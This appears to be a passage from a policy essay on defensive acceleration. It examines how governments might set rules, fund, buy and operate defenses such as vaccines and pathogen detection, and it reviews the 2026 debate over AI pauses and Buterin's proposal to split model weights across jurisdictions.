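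Mandated diffusion conflicts with d/acc's preference for defense. An engineer who is free to take a vaccine method to a competitor is also free to take a method for training dangerous AI. To favor defense, a government would have to decide which knowledge should spread. That requires officials to judge particular technologies and often particular companies, which they don't have to do when they mandate a common charging port.

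Taxing companies for keeping secrets could also worsen the problem Nielsen raised, by leaving vaccine makers with even less of the value they create. Governments can avoid this by paying for the knowledge they release. In 1839 the French government gave Louis Daguerre and the son of his late partner lifetime pensions in return for an early method of photography, then published it for anyone to use, though Daguerre had just patented it in England. A health ministry could do the same with a vaccine recipe, but that would make the government a buyer as well as a rule-maker.

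### Buying vaccines without picking winners

An emergency vaccine purchase is a good test of the game-player rule. The American government acted as a player when it chose six companies for Operation Warp Speed, which a strict reading of the rule forbids.

A more neutral method is an advance market commitment, a form of advance purchase. The buyer publishes a specification and a price, then pays any company that meets them, so nobody has to choose the winners in advance. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. GSK and Pfizer qualified first, and the Serum Institute of India qualified about ten years later with a cheaper vaccine.

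Suppose six companies each need $1 billion to develop a vaccine, and each has a 40 percent chance of success. If the government pays all the development costs, it spends $6 billion. If it instead promises $2.5 billion to each company that succeeds, every company breaks even on average. The government expects 2.4 successes, so its average cost is again $6 billion.

The two methods cost the same on average but put the risk on different people. Under the promise, a company needs $1 billion of its own before it knows whether the vaccine works. Pfizer could afford that in 2020, but Moderna needed money during its trials. A university team with a promising open-source vaccine would find it even harder to borrow $1 billion against a 40 percent chance of payment. Even a neutral offer can therefore favor large companies, which is the opposite of what Buterin wants.

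The neutral method is also harder to set up quickly. In the spring of 2020, nobody knew how well a COVID-19 vaccine could work, so officials might have set a specification that was too lax or too strict. They could have corrected it later, but companies would then have had less reason to trust the next promise.

The strict version of the rule would probably have led to more deaths in 2020. A looser version would let a government choose companies in an emergency if it published its criteria first, explained each choice and accepted an audit afterward. That would keep much of the protection against favoritism and still let the government help a company like Moderna. It would also allow most of what the critics want from a public buyer.

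Delivering the doses is a separate problem, because somebody has to open clinics in towns where no company can make money from them. A government can pay a charity or a pharmacy chain to do it, but if neither is willing, the government has to hire the nurses itself.

### The debate in the autumn of 2026

In his 2026 statements, Buterin says more about who controls powerful technology than about what public agencies should supply. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, May 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and helps people coordinate without taking away their freedom.

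In his November essay against Scott Alexander's "plan C", Buterin borrows a moral argument from Alexander's own earlier writing, which recommended methods that would still make the world better if everybody used them. A plan for the good companies to race ahead fails that test because every company thinks it is good. Applied to governments, the test favors a treaty that binds all sides over a national program to win the race. Buterin had reached the same conclusion about chips in 2025.

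On governments, Alexander is closer to Buterin than the dispute suggests. Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* that his "first-choice solution is that everyone including governments agree on a mutual pause". His second choice is a pause among the companies most concerned with safety. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause, even though he opposes a campaign focused on getting people to quit AI companies and raise the alarm. Much of the quarrel is therefore about what to do if governments fail to agree. Alexander's preferred plan and the one Buterin proposed in 2025 both need states that can negotiate, inspect and enforce.

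Buterin also suggested a "transparent sandbox" to prevent any single organization from controlling a model, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). It would physically split the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, across several jurisdictions. For example, data centers in three countries could each hold 40 layers of a 120-layer model. Every request would have to pass through all three, so any of them could stop the model. As with the three signatures, this works only if the countries stay independent of each other and guard their parts well. Anyone who stole copies of all three parts would have the whole model.

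Other parts of the proposal could make international oversight of AI harder. Buterin sympathizes with laboratories that publish their models' weights, and EconoTimes reports that he thinks public weights could reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. But nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them. A regulator can order a company to fix or withdraw a closed model, but with an open model it has to act before publication or focus on the people who misuse it. Publishing weights is compatible with international oversight for models of moderate power, but governments would have to choose between the two for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

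Buterin also complains that AI companies' plans for sharing their profits focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. This is a fair criticism, but a claim is enforceable only if a court can hear it and someone can collect the money. A tax treaty could provide for both. He has identified a job for public authorities but has not yet explained who should do it.

Some AI safety researchers want governments to do much more, and sooner. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Amodei's plan relies too heavily on slowing down in the United States alone. He thinks making the risk very small would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that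 the United States is serious, and then negotiate.

Under Buterin's 2025 proposal, governments would build the means to pause AI development now but save the pause for a critical moment. Lifland would start with a pause and, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Buterin would probably be uncomfortable with that fallback, since it again depends on one country staying ahead. But his own proposal has no obvious fallback if a major chip-making country refuses to sign.

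### Defensive acceleration with a public budget

Other supporters of defensive acceleration start with companies or government programs. Matt Clifford of Entrepreneur First called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today". His incubator's program paid people's living costs for 12 weeks while they looked for a cofounder and an idea, then gave them another 12 weeks of preparation for raising money from investors.

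This version is privately funded, but it may need a public buyer sooner than Buterin's does. Many of the likely customers for a new pathogen detector are health agencies, hospitals and armies. A company can test software on customers in six months, but a vaccine trial takes far longer, and investors will be reluctant to fund the next several years unless a government has promised to buy the product. Clifford himself has worked in both business and government, and helped lead Britain's first AI safety summit.

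The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, gives government a larger part from the beginning. Its 2025 collection *The Launch Sequence* proposes ways to prepare the United States for advanced AI, including genetic sequencing to detect new pathogens and a large effort to use AI to rewrite insecure open-source software. Buterin wants both kinds of technology too, but the institute treats federal agencies as the natural source of money for its plans. It has separately recommended applying the methods of Operation Warp Speed, including advance purchases, to other problems.

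Much of this money could go to outside groups, so the state would not need to run every laboratory. That makes the institute's approach fairly compatible with d/acc. A company that relies on one federal department can still have its funding canceled, as Moderna did in 2025. Neither version covers much of the work of operating defenses after the original project ends, such as sampling sewage or replacing a small town's pump controller.

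The table uses "rule-setter" for the role of mandating and "funder" for the role of paying.

| Role of government | Who accepts it, and since when | What remains undeveloped |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-setter | Buterin: treaties and conditional intervention in 2023, liability and the hardware pause in January 2025, mandated diffusion in December 2025 | How to bind armies, choose the three signers and punish a country that cheats |
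| Funder | Buterin: public research in 2023 and up to $5 billion for defenses in 2024. The Institute for Progress: a wider federal program in 2025 | Permanent budgets for monitoring, maintenance and local staff |
| Buyer | The Institute for Progress: advance purchases modeled on Warp Speed. Entrepreneur First: only by implication, since some of its startups would need public customers | A version of Buterin's game-player rule that allows emergency purchases and helps small companies |
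| Operator | Buterin: only narrow tasks such as weekly signatures and inspections, in January 2025 | Who runs clinics, samples sewage and helps small utilities when volunteers and companies don't |
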